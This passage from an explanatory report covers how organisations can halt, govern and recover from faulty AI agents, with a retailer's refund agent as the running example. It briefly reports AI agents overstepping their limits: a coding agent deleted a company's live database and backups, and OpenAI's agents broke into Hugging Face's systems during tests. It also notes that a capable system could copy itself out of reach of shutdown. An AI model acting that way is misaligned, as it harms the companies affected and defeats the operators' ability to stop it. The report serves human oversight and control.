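Backups also need to be kept separate. In April 2026, another coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single command did this and caused a 30-hour outage. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data and that the cloud provider did not ask for confirmation. In both cases the details come mainly from the affected customer, but the accounts agree that the agent had permission to delete live data.

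### The dispute over kill switches

Calls for mandatory AI kill switches grew in 2026, and several critics replied that the term is misleading. Perez argues that the term suggests a single decisive act, when an agent may depend on a model, a program, outside tools and servers that different companies control. Stopping the model leaves the program running with instructions it has already received, and stopping the program leaves the model available to others. In Hall's article, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute calls the idea of a single switch "reductive". Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers the phrase "ecosystem of actions" for the steps that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system.

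Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", because an operator that controls the servers can unplug a cable. Vermeer thinks such measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far, but that a global halt would be almost impossible.

These views are largely compatible. The retailer controls the refund agent's payment key and the server its program runs on, so it can stop the payments without having to work out how to halt AI everywhere. It still has to deal with the queue and any helpers, a small-scale version of the problem the critics raise. Feldgoise and colleagues similarly distinguish between someone misusing a commercial model, whom its provider can block, and an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge, which several companies may have to work together to stop.

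Perez's review of incidents suggests that even local halts are often missing. Two language models classified 1,213 reported cases of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases involving agents or physical harm mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of informational, economic or social harm mostly lacked someone with clear authority. Systems that were stopped early may never have appeared in the database, so the 80% probably overstates how often operators fail to halt a faulty system. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that operators have installed a cut-off just because one would be easy to build.

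Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that nobody yet knows how well these methods would work against a highly capable system designed to evade them. Unplugging a server does not stop a system that has already copied itself to another server its operator cannot find. In ordinary deployments, according to Vermeer, a company may be reluctant to use even a switch that works, because shutting the system down costs money and may help competitors.

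## Who may stop it, and on what evidence

In the main example, the retailer lost $5,400 during the two hours it took to order a halt. It should have decided in advance who could give the order and how sure that person had to be.

### Ability, authority and responsibility

In *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don't have*, Norton (2026) writes that an organisation facing an AI incident needs to know who owns the risk, who has the authority to intervene and how to isolate the system. The answers may involve three different people. At the retailer, the on-call engineer can revoke the agent's payment key, the head of operations has the authority to order a halt, and the finance director has to explain any loss to the board. This works well enough in office hours, but at three in the morning the head of operations is asleep and the engineer does not have permission to revoke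 the key.

At every hour, somebody on duty should have both the ability and the authority to halt the agent, though one person doesn't have to hold all three roles. The US Code of Federal Regulations similarly requires each offshore oil and gas facility to have one person with "ultimate work authority". All personnel must know who that person is, including when the role passes to someone else. If several facilities work together, one person must have authority over the whole operation. The retailer may need the same arrangement if one team runs the agent and another runs the payment system.

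### Any worker, one engineer or a committee

Toyota's assembly workers can pull a cord when they find a problem. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) explains that the cord is first of all a call for help, contrary to the common claim that it lets any worker stop the whole factory. Pulling it sounds an alarm and turns on a yellow light while the line keeps moving to the end of the current work cycle, perhaps 5 to 30 seconds away. If a team leader helps fix the problem and pulls the cord again in that time, the line doesn't stop. Otherwise it stops at a point where workers are between tasks. Only one segment stops at first, because small stocks of cars between segments keep the others going for a few minutes.

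*The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007) reports that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant with similar cords pulled them twice a week. Ford's plant is unlikely to have had only a thousandth as many problems. The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Jeff Liker, co-author of a handbook on Toyota's methods, told Lean Blog that Ford had also appointed team leaders to answer the cords, but its finance department then warned that it might abolish the role unless the team leaders proved its value.

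Offshore workers have a more immediate right to stop work. Anyone may do so if there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, and colleagues must obey at once. The person in charge then makes sure the work stops in an orderly way.

Most companies give fewer people authority over their software. Some appoint an incident commander, who coordinates the response to a serious incident and can give orders to several teams. The table uses invented but plausible times to show how the choice might affect the refund agent at night.

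| Who may order a halt | Time to decide | Extra loss if the fault is real | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee | 5 min | $225 | More unnecessary halts |
| On-call engineer | 15 min | $675 | May not know what a halt costs the business |
| Incident commander | 30 min | $1,350 | Someone must declare an incident first |
| Executive | 2 h | $5,400 | May be asleep or travelling |
| Committee | 8 h | $21,600 | Cannot meet until morning |

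The retailer can give different people authority over halts of different sizes. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account. Any customer service employee might be allowed to hold one suspicious refund, while the on-call engineer could stop all payments. An executive or committee is better suited to slower decisions, such as whether to withdraw the agent permanently.

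### When the expected loss justifies a halt

The person with authority will rarely be certain that a fault is real. A simple rule compares the expected loss from waiting with the cost of halting:

**halt if probability of a real fault × loss from waiting > cost of halting**

Suppose that holding payments costs the retailer $400 an hour in complaints, lost sales and staff time, whether or not there is a fault. Waiting costs an extra $2,700 an hour if there is a fault and nothing if there isn't. The expected costs are equal when the probability of a fault is 400 ÷ 2,700, or about 15%. The engineer should therefore halt the agent when the probability is higher than that, even if the agent is probably healthy.

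If the only evidence is a type of alert that is right about 15% of the time, halting and waiting cost about the same, so the engineer's best course is to get more evidence quickly. Four employees could check 24 recent requests in half an hour, at five minutes per request. The table shows how the result would change the probability of a fault, assuming that the agent pays either 1% of requests wrongly (normal) or 10% (faulty).

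| Wrong payments among 24 requests | Probability of a real fault | Expected loss from waiting, per hour | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $50 | Keep running |
| One | 17% | $460 | Halt, by a narrow margin |
| Two | 69% | $1,860 | Halt |

The threshold for stopping a system also depends on how much harm waiting or stopping could do. The threshold is lower when the harm could be irreversible, because the loss from waiting is greater. It is higher when other people depend heavily on the service, because stopping it does more damage.

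| Situation | Loss from waiting, per hour | Cost of halting, per hour | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary refund fault | $2,700 | $400 | 15% |
| The fault also reveals customers' addresses, a harm the retailer values at $20,000 an hour | $22,700 | $400 | 2% |
| The agent also arranges urgent replacements of medical supplies | $2,700 | $2,000 | 74% |

If a halt cost $3,000 an hour, the retailer could not justify one even if it were certain about the fault. It would have to look for a narrower measure, such as stopping refunds while replacements continued.

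Restarting can also have a one-off cost. When a stopped segment of Toyota's line restarts, workers have to get back in sync, like cars moving off one by one at a green light. Suppose that restarting the refund agent takes $1,000 of engineers' time. A real fault would eventually require a halt and restart anyway, so this cost matters most for false alarms. If staff can find out within half an hour whether the fault is real, the threshold for halting rises from 15% to 51%. If they need eight hours, it rises only to 19%. Reducing the cost of a restart therefore lets an organisation halt on weaker evidence.

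The probabilities and losses will be rough guesses in a real incident. The rule is still useful because it shows that uncertainty alone is not a reason to keep a system running.

### Triggers agreed in advance

People may have to decide before they have all the information, as Mark Nitzberg told Hall. In the same article, Eran Kahana argued that a kill switch depends on companies deciding beforehand how they will respond. If the retailer's staff do the arithmetic in advance, the engineer on duty only has to recognise the situation.

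*Technical specifications*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires US nuclear reactors to have safety limits on important measurements. The operator must shut a reactor down if it exceeds one, and automatic protection must act before the reactor reaches the limit. Reactors also have minimum conditions for the equipment needed for safe operation. If equipment falls below them, the operator must shut the reactor down or follow an approved remedy, even if the reactor seems normal.

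The rule about equipment would suit AI systems well, because an agent whose monitor has failed may be healthy but nobody can tell. The retailer's list of triggers might be:

- If approvals exceed a set share of requests in an hour, payments go on hold automatically.
- If staff find two or more wrong payments among 24 requests, the on-call engineer must halt the agent.
- If the monitor is down for an hour, staff check a sample by hand or hold payments until it returns.
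- If the agent seems to be revealing personal data, anyone on duty may close it.

A time limit can also trigger a stop. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests. OpenAI's on-call staff had looked into related activity in June and advised that the test need not stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that, for the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. As with Toyota's cord, work stops by default if nobody resolves the problem in time.

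The half hour begins only when staff receive the alert, which OpenAI aims to send within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something. An agent could therefore run for an hour even if everyone met the targets. For the refund agent, that hour would cost $2,700, but an agent breaking into another company's computers could do far more damage. At the time of its technical report, OpenAI was still building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responded.

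Agreed triggers cover only failures that someone imagined, so staff also need authority to halt a system that has not reached any trigger. Triggers can also be too easy to change. A manager facing a busy weekend might raise the limit on approvals to avoid a halt. The retailer could let any engineer tighten a trigger immediately but require a second person's approval to loosen one.

### Why restarting should need more approvals

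An unnecessary half-hour halt costs the retailer $200. Restarting the agent while the fault remains costs it $21,600 if staff take another eight hours to notice. Staff also have more time to decide on a restart than on a halt, because the harm has already stopped.

Requiring more approvals makes a timely halt less likely. Suppose three managers can approve one, and each is independently available and willing 80% of the time. A prompt halt happens in 51% of cases if all three must agree, and in 99% if any one of them is enough. Letting any one manager halt the agent causes more false alarms, because one mistaken manager can stop it. But 13 false alarms at $200 each would cost the retailer no more than one extra hour of the fault.

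Offshore and nuclear rules both make restarting harder than stopping. Any offshore worker can stop dangerous work, but only the person with ultimate work authority can decide that the danger has passed, and that decision must be recorded in writing. A reactor that has exceeded a safety limit cannot restart until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorises it. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

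However, strict restart rules can discourage people from halting the agent. An engineer who expects two days of meetings before it can run again will want to be very sure of the fault before stopping it. Toyota avoids this problem by letting the team leader cancel the stop if the fault is fixed in time. The retailer could let the on-call engineer release a hold when a check suggests a false alarm, and require a second approval only after a confirmed fault.

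### When the developer controls the model

A retailer that rents its agent's model from a developer can halt the agent, and the developer can halt the model for all its customers. Each has information the other lacks. The developer may notice the same fault across many customers, while the retailer knows what its agent does and what a halt would cost. Neither should need the other's permission to halt. If the developer withdraws a model and later restores it, the retailer should also check the agent before letting it make payments again.

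A government can overrule the company that runs an AI system. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide. One, Fable 5, returned on 1 July. The other, Mythos 5, returned only for about 100 vetted US institutions.

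Maldonado (2026) points out in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline without warning. The government had acted after learning of a way around the model's safeguards, but it published no standard for issuing or lifting the order. Maldonado argues that, unless there was a credible risk of catastrophe, the government should first have told Anthropic about the weakness confidentially and given it time to fix it. The case for a narrower response is strong if the dangerous ability was already available in other models, as Anthropic maintained. The deployers had no part in the decision and could not predict when the service would return.

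Deployers can prepare for some of this in their contracts. TechTarget advises chief information officers to consider intervention capabilities when negotiating with AI vendors, even before any law requires such capabilities. The retailer's contract might name a contact who answers at night, require notice of suspensions where possible, and give the retailer the logs it needs to investigate. It cannot guarantee notice of a government order that the developer did not expect.

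### Why people with authority still hesitate

A formal right to stop work may change little by itself. For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), a researcher accompanied six repair crews at a water company during three months of fieldwork. The crews often stopped a job, usually by handing it to another crew, and saw this as finding the best way to get it done. Safety procedures sometimes made them consider stopping but seldom led them to do it, because the next crew would probably have faced the same obstacle.

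Havinga and colleagues conclude that offering workers another way to finish a job may do more to get them to stop unsafe work than stop-work policies or assertiveness training. They studied one organisation and mostly routine repairs, so the result may not hold in an emergency. Earlier focus groups that they cite did find policies useful, because workers could point to them as a reason for stopping. For the retailer, the study suggests that an engineer will halt the agent more readily if staff can take over the refunds than if customers will get no refunds at all.

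Workers may also be afraid to stop work. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reports that new workers may feel intimidated and that experienced colleagues may insist they have always done the job this way. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* cites a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping work. The offshore rules therefore grant the right to stop "without fear of reprisal".

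Protection is especially important under the 15% rule. If an engineer halts the agent whenever the probability of a fault reaches 15%, about 85% of the halts made at that threshold will be unnecessary. A manager who treats each of these as a mistake will teach the engineer to wait for near certainty. Even at a 50% probability, each hour of waiting costs the retailer an expected $950 more than halting.

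Managers should judge a halt by what the engineer knew at the time, and thank people for reasonable halts that turn out to be unnecessary. They should also protect people who reasonably decided not to halt, but they need not protect anyone who commits sabotage. Havinga and colleagues note that some companies have workers sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, which lets the company hold them accountable after an accident. An on-call engineer who had signed one might be blamed for a failure that the company had given no one the means to detect.

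### ISACA's 2026 poll

ISACA, a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern computer systems, asked respondents to its 2026 poll how quickly their organisations could halt an AI system because of a security incident. The global results are based on more than 3,400 responses (ISACA, 2026). *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (ISACA, 2026) gives separate figures for Europe, based on 681 responses collected in February.

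| Answer | Global | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Don't know how quickly they could halt it | 56% | 59% |
| Within 60 minutes | 32% | Not given |
| Within 30 minutes | Not given | 21% |
| More than 60 minutes | 7% | Not given |
| Board or executives responsible if AI causes harm | 28% | 38% |
| Don't know who is responsible | 20% | 20% |

The 32% and 21% figures are for different time limits, so they do not show that European organisations are slower. Respondents who answered "don't know" may also work for organisations that can halt their systems quickly, since an auditor or privacy specialist may have no reason to know how long a halt takes, even if the engineers practise it every month. ISACA suggests that most European organisations' AI systems could run unchecked for more than half an hour, but the poll shows only that this is possible. Among the global respondents who gave a time, about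 82% said an hour or less.

Those estimates may be optimistic, because few respondents' organisations test them. Only 12% told ISACA that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process.

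All the respondents worked in what ISACA calls "digital trust", which includes IT audit, governance, cybersecurity and privacy. They probably know more about controls than most employees but less about a particular system than the engineers who run it. ISACA sells AI courses and credentials, so it benefits from concern about the subject. The poll is good evidence that knowledge of shutdown arrangements is patchy among people whose work often involves checking them, but it can't measure how long halting a system would take.

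### What a shutdown drill should measure

A drill replaces these estimates with measured times. It should time detection, decision and halt separately, because a single total conceals where the delay is. Suppose the retailer runs a drill without warning the person on duty:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:00 | The monitor raises an alert about a simulated fault |
| 03:07 | The on-call engineer acknowledges it |
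| 03:10 | The engineer calls the head of operations, who does not answer |
| 03:52 | A deputy orders the halt |
| 03:58 | The engineer revokes the payment key |
| 04:03 | The last payment leaves the queue |

The decision took 52 minutes and the halt took 11. In a real fault, these delays would have cost $2,340 and $495. Buying a faster switch would save little, while letting the engineer decide alone could save up to 45 minutes, or about $2,000. Payments in the drill also continued for five minutes after the engineer revoked the key, which a test of the key alone would have missed.

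Some drills should use false alarms, so that staff practise recognising a healthy system as well as a faulty one. Others should remove a key person or a familiar tool. Reviewers should record the slowest response times as well as the average, because an average can hide a night when nobody answered. They should also check that the engineer knew who could approve the restart.

The retailer can run most drills on a test copy, but only a live drill will show whether real payments stop. Holding payments for 15 minutes would cost about $100 at the earlier rate. A hospital or emergency service might find any live halt too dangerous and would have to rely more on simulation.

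One successful drill is weak evidence that the procedure is reliable. Even after ten successes in a row, the retailer could only be 95% confident that the procedure fails less than about a quarter of the time. Toyota's workers get far more practice because they use the cord thousands of times a week for ordinary problems. If the retailer's staff also used small holds routinely, they would know the controls much better when a serious fault occurred.

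### Commercial pressure to keep running

A company with a good shutdown switch, clear authority and practised staff may still choose not to halt a system, for the commercial reasons Michael Vermeer described to Hall. The cost of a halt is immediate and visible, and often falls on the team that ordered it. The loss it prevents never appears in the accounts, so a manager who acted in time may seem to have wasted $400 an hour.

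The incentive to halt is weaker still when other people bear the harm. Suppose the fault makes the refund agent refuse valid claims, which costs customers $2,700 an hour and the retailer only $500 an hour in lost business. The retailer would wait until it was 80% sure of the fault if it counted only its own loss, but would halt at about 13% if it also counted the customers' loss.

Companies do sometimes accept a large loss. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026), and said that its wider response had delayed its research at significant cost. But the failure was public, and continuing as before would also have damaged its reputation. A retailer with a fault that nobody outside the company has noticed is under much less pressure to stop.

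Some arrangements that speed up a halt also weaken the commercial pressure against it. Under a time limit like OpenAI's, a manager who wants to keep the agent running has to find evidence that it is healthy and cannot simply postpone the decision. The retailer can also give shutdown authority to someone whose bonus does not depend on the agent's output, and charge the cost of a halt to a central budget. Its board could review late halts as well as unnecessary ones, with an estimate of what each delay cost customers.

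Customers and staff will, however, stop relying on a service that halts at every alert, and Maldonado warns that sudden shutdowns of American models will push users towards models that no US authority can switch off. The retailer should therefore make halts less disruptive as well as easier to order, by using narrow holds and having staff ready to take over the refunds.

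## Keeping the service running without the AI

Halting an AI system stops its useful work as well as any harm it is causing, so engineers are more willing to order a halt if a fallback can take over. The fallback has to start quickly and handle enough of the requests to keep the service running.

### How a backlog grows and clears

Suppose the retailer's staff can handle 150 of the 600 requests that arrive each hour. At five minutes a request, this takes 13 people. The other 450 requests join a queue, so a four-hour halt leaves 1,800 waiting. After the restart, the agent has to deal with new requests as well as old ones. If it can handle 900 an hour, it has 300 an hour to spare and needs six hours to clear the queue. In general:

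**backlog = (requests per hour − fallback capacity) × hours halted**

**hours to clear = backlog ÷ (capacity after restart − requests per hour)**

The result of the second formula depends heavily on spare capacity. An agent that could handle only 650 requests an hour would need 36 hours to clear the queue, and one that could handle only 600 would never catch up. If the 13 employees kept working alongside the faster agent, the queue would clear in four hours instead of six. But engineers may prefer to restart the agent cautiously, at half speed. It would then handle 450 requests an hour, and even with the staff's help the queue would stay at 1,800.

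Long halts are disproportionately bad for customers. A half-hour halt leaves 225 requests waiting, which the agent clears in 45 minutes. A four-hour halt lasts eight times as long but causes 64 times as much total waiting, because more customers wait and each waits longer. The cost of $400 an hour used earlier is therefore reasonable only for short halts.

The retailer may also want the same employees for the repair work. Checking the 6,300 requests that the faulty agent handled would take 13 people about 40 hours each, and they could not process new refunds during that time.

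### Comparing the fallbacks

The table gives invented but plausible figures for the refund agent.

| Fallback | Requests an hour | Quality | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 150 | Good if they are in practice | Minutes by day, hours at night |
| Fixed rules | 240 | Consistent but crude | Minutes if engineers have already built them |
| Older model | 600 | Somewhat worse, and may share the fault | Minutes to a day |
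| Another supplier's model | Up to 600 | Unknown until tested | Minutes if already connected, otherwise weeks |
| Refusing new work | 0 | No wrong payments | Immediate |

The fixed rule might be to pay any refund of less than $25 once the warehouse has received the parcel. If half of all requests are for less than $25, and the parcel has arrived in 80% of those cases, the rule covers 240 requests an hour. Someone who discovered the rule could send back empty boxes, but would gain less than $25 each time. If staff handle 150 of the remaining requests each hour, a four-hour halt would leave 840 requests waiting, compared with 1,800 without the rule.

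An older model can be worth using even if it makes more mistakes. If holding payments costs $400 an hour, the older model is cheaper as long as it wrongly pays less than about 2.3% of requests, which is the normal 1% plus the 1.3% that would cost another $400 an hour. The retailer has to measure the older model's error rate beforehand, and switching to it won't help if the fault is in something both versions use, such as the delivery records.

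Refusing new work only delays it for some businesses, while others lose it. A customer who can't request a refund today will probably try again tomorrow, but a passenger who can't book a taxi will usually find another way home.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, requests for confirmation spiked, and some taxis added to the congestion while they waited for an answer.

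Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The number on duty during the power cut may have been different. One person can probably support 43 cars if the cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them request help at once. If 800 cars sent requests together and each took a minute to answer, 70 people would need more than 11 minutes to handle them all, even with no requests from other cities.

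Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. A car that stops in a traffic lane is not in a safe state. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

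Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account broadly supports this view. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and later said it was adapting them to its current scale. But more staff might not have been enough, because remote employees can't help a car that has lost its connection, and the power cut also disabled mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

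Waymo eventually paused the service and brought the cars back to its depots in waves. Its representatives told a city hearing that they had waited because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. These are good reasons to finish trips already under way, but Waymo could still have refused new ones.

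One of Waymo's main remedies was to reduce the demand on its staff. In a widespread power cut, it can now send instructions to the whole fleet, so cars don't need to send staff a request about each dark traffic light. Waymo also seems quicker to limit its service now. Before a storm in November 2026, it reduced its fleet, then paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets.

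The refund agent could overload its human backup in the same way. If it normally refers 5% of requests to staff, three people can deal with the 30 an hour. If a warehouse system fails and the agent can no longer check whether parcels have arrived, it might refer half its requests, or 300 an hour, which would take 25 people. The retailer therefore needs to know how many requests the agent will refer on a bad day as well as an average one.

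### Suppliers that fail together

A company can rent a second model in case the first goes down, but both may depend on the same cloud provider. Suppose each model is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the outages are independent, both models will be down together for less than an hour a year. If half of each model's downtime comes from failures at a shared cloud provider, both will be down together for about 44 hours a year.

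A cloud outage in October 2025 affected many financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The British government has since begun to designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. Regulators oversee the services these suppliers provide to the sector. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) lists nine, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. None is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Financial firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers.

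Many of these firms lack deep knowledge of the AI they buy. A 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that 53% of firms' most important AI systems came from third parties, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for their own, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts (Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). A contract may entitle a firm to compensation for an outage, but the firm still needs another way to process refunds while the AI is down.

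When a popular model fails, its other customers may all turn to the same alternative, which could then be overloaded as Waymo's staff were. The retailer could reserve capacity with a second supplier and routinely send it 5% of requests. The retailer would also learn whether its prompts and tools work with the second model.

A halt imposed by the developer or a government can last much longer than one the retailer starts itself. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that a forced shutdown of an AI developer's models could disrupt businesses around the world, and advises them to have a plan. Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 19 days in June 2026. After a halt that long, with staff handling 150 requests an hour, the retailer would have more than 200,000 requests waiting, and the agent would need another four weeks to clear them. A few employees can cover a short halt,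 but for a long one the retailer would need a second model or many more people.

### "The AI Resilience Gap"

British financial regulators already require firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the maximum tolerable level of disruption, and to be able to stay within it even in severe but plausible circumstances. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a tolerance based only on how long a service is unavailable will miss AI's silent failures. For example, if a bank's credit model starts to misjudge applicants when the bank enters a new market, the bank will record no breach because the service is still available.

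Shelby proposes five steps:

1. List the AI components that each important service depends on, including any inside purchased software.
2. Rate each component by how critical it is and how easily the firm could manage without it.
3. Set limits on wrong answers as well as on outages, and decide in advance when a deteriorating model counts as having failed.
4. Give every component a working fallback, except those that are both unimportant and easy to replace.
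5. Add up everything that depends on each supplier, because a supplier may be critical even if no single use of it is.

In the second step, Shelby calls a component "irreducible" if the firm has no way to continue without it. For example, a machine learning model that monitors a bank's transactions is irreducible if the bank has got rid of the fixed rules the model replaced. A customer service assistant is less dangerous while human staff can still take over its work, but managers may cut those staff because the assistant is doing well. If the retailer kept only four of its 13 people, they could handle 48 requests an hour, and a four-hour halt would leave about 2,200 requests waiting.

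The fourth step also covers the loss of skill. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the staff meant to take over have left or no longer know how to do the work. This is plausible, but the paper has no data on how quickly people lose these skills. The retailer could reduce the risk by always sending 5% of requests to staff. Each of the 13 would handle two or three an hour, which adds up to two and a half people's work. A drill would then show whether they can manage 150.

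Shelby's criticism applies better to firms that measure only outages than to the rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, requires a time limit in every tolerance, but firms must also consider other measures, such as the number or value of transactions interrupted. The PRA recognises that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm can't be sure that its data is correct. Under the FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, firms should consider customers' financial losses and any loss of data integrity. A bank can therefore set a limit on wrong answers under the existing rules, although neither regulator specifically requires one.

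### Setting a limit on wrong answers

The retailer could use the same method as a bank. Suppose it decides that no single fault should cost more than $10,000 in extra wrong refunds. At $2,700 an hour, the main fault reaches this limit in 3.7 hours. If the retailer needs two hours to decide on a halt and half an hour to carry it out, it has 1.2 hours to detect the fault. The eight hours in the original example would be far too slow, so the retailer would have to improve its monitoring or let the on-call engineer decide alone.

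A limit on the error rate is simpler to state but can be hard to measure. Suppose the retailer considers the agent to have failed if it pays more than 3% of requests wrongly. The earlier random check of 48 decisions per shift would catch a rise to 3% only about 17% of the time. To catch it 80% of the time, staff would need to check about 300 cases, which would take 25 hours of work. Shelby acknowledges that deterioration is harder to monitor in a rented model, whose version may change without notice.

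The retailer also needs a limit on delay, because halting the agent replaces wrong payments with late ones. Suppose it promises every customer an answer within 24 hours. If staff work around the clock and take requests in order, the halt can last up to 32 hours before anyone waits longer than that. The retailer could gain more time by bringing back a slightly faulty agent, but under FCA guidance, resuming a degraded service is usually appropriate only if the benefits outweigh the harm of staying closed.

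Both regulators expect firms to account for peak demand. If refund requests double to 1,200 an hour after Christmas, a four-hour halt will leave 4,200 waiting, and an agent that can handle only 900 an hour will fall further behind even after it restarts. The retailer would need temporary staff or a broader fixed rule in place before the holidays.

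## Responding to an incident, from alert to restart

After halting the refund agent, the retailer still has to find the cause, fix it and decide when to restart the agent. Suppose that at 22:00 an engineer releases a new version of the agent's prompt that accidentally omits the 30-day limit on returns. The agent starts refunding late returns, and its error rate rises from 1% to 10%. As in the main example, the retailer takes eight hours to detect the fault, two to decide and half an hour to halt the agent.

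| Time | Stage | Who acts | What they hand on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Alert | Early-shift employee | Three suspicious payments, to the on-call engineer |
| 06:40 | Confirmation | On-call engineer | Two wrong payments among 24 checked |
| 07:00 | Grading | On-call engineer | A severity grade and estimated loss, to the incident commander |
| 08:00 | Order to halt | Incident commander | A clear order, to operations |
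| 08:30 | Containment | Operations | Proof that payments have stopped, to the commander |
| 10:00 | Evidence | Operations | A protected copy of the records, to the investigators |
| 12:00 | Search for those affected | Operations and finance | A list of wrong payments, to communications |
| 14:00 | Correction | Communications | Customers' replies, to the commander |
| 15:00 | Staged restart | Commander and a second approver | Test results at each stage |
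| Within two weeks | Review | Everyone involved | Repairs, each with an owner and a deadline |

The incident commander makes the decisions and keeps track of them. Operations engineers halt, investigate and repair the agent. Communications tells customers, staff and the press what has happened, using facts the commander has confirmed. In a small company, one person may fill two roles, but an engineer can't easily search logs and answer journalists at the same time.

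### The NIST and CoSAI frameworks

The retailer could base its plan on two published frameworks. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), also known as SP 800-61 revision 3, contains NIST's general advice. The previous version, from 2012, treated incident response as a separate job for specialists, because incidents were fairly rare and recovery usually took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new version divides the work among six functions that involve the whole organisation. Three (govern, identify and protect) prepare for incidents, and the other three (detect, respond and recover) deal with them. The new version leaves out detailed technical instructions because they change too quickly for a fixed document.

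The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, adds AI-specific steps to the NIST sequence in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). These steps include saving a model's prompts and disabling an agent's tools.

Both frameworks are mainly about attacks. Nelson and colleagues cover only cybersecurity events, which don't include an authorised engineer's mistake with a prompt. CoSAI counts drift and harmful outputs as AI incidents, but most of its procedures assume an attacker. Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (May 2026) presented NIST's plan to write separate guidance for attacks on AI and for harm from AI misuse or malfunction. The guidance on misuse and malfunction would focus particularly on national security and public safety, so a retailer may still have to adapt advice written for other purposes.

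Most of the steps carry over well, but security teams sometimes delay containment to watch an attacker and gather evidence. The refund agent's fault involves no attacker, so the retailer has no such reason to wait.

### Confirming the alert and appointing a lead

The on-call engineer first checks that the alert is real. Four employees check 24 recent requests and find two wrong payments. If the retailer had adopted the triggers suggested earlier, the engineer would now have to halt the agent. Waiting until 08:00 for the commander's order costs another $3,600.

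The engineer also grades the incident. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how important the system is, how the incident affects services and data, and how easily the organisation can recover. They advise against handling incidents in order of arrival. For an AI agent, the retailer should also consider how quickly the harm is growing.

| Grade | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | The agent reveals customers' addresses | Close the agent; wake the commander, a lawyer and an executive |
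| Serious | It pays 10% of requests wrongly, an extra $2,700 an hour | Stop payments; wake the commander |
| Minor | It pays 2% wrongly, an extra $300 an hour | Investigate the same day |

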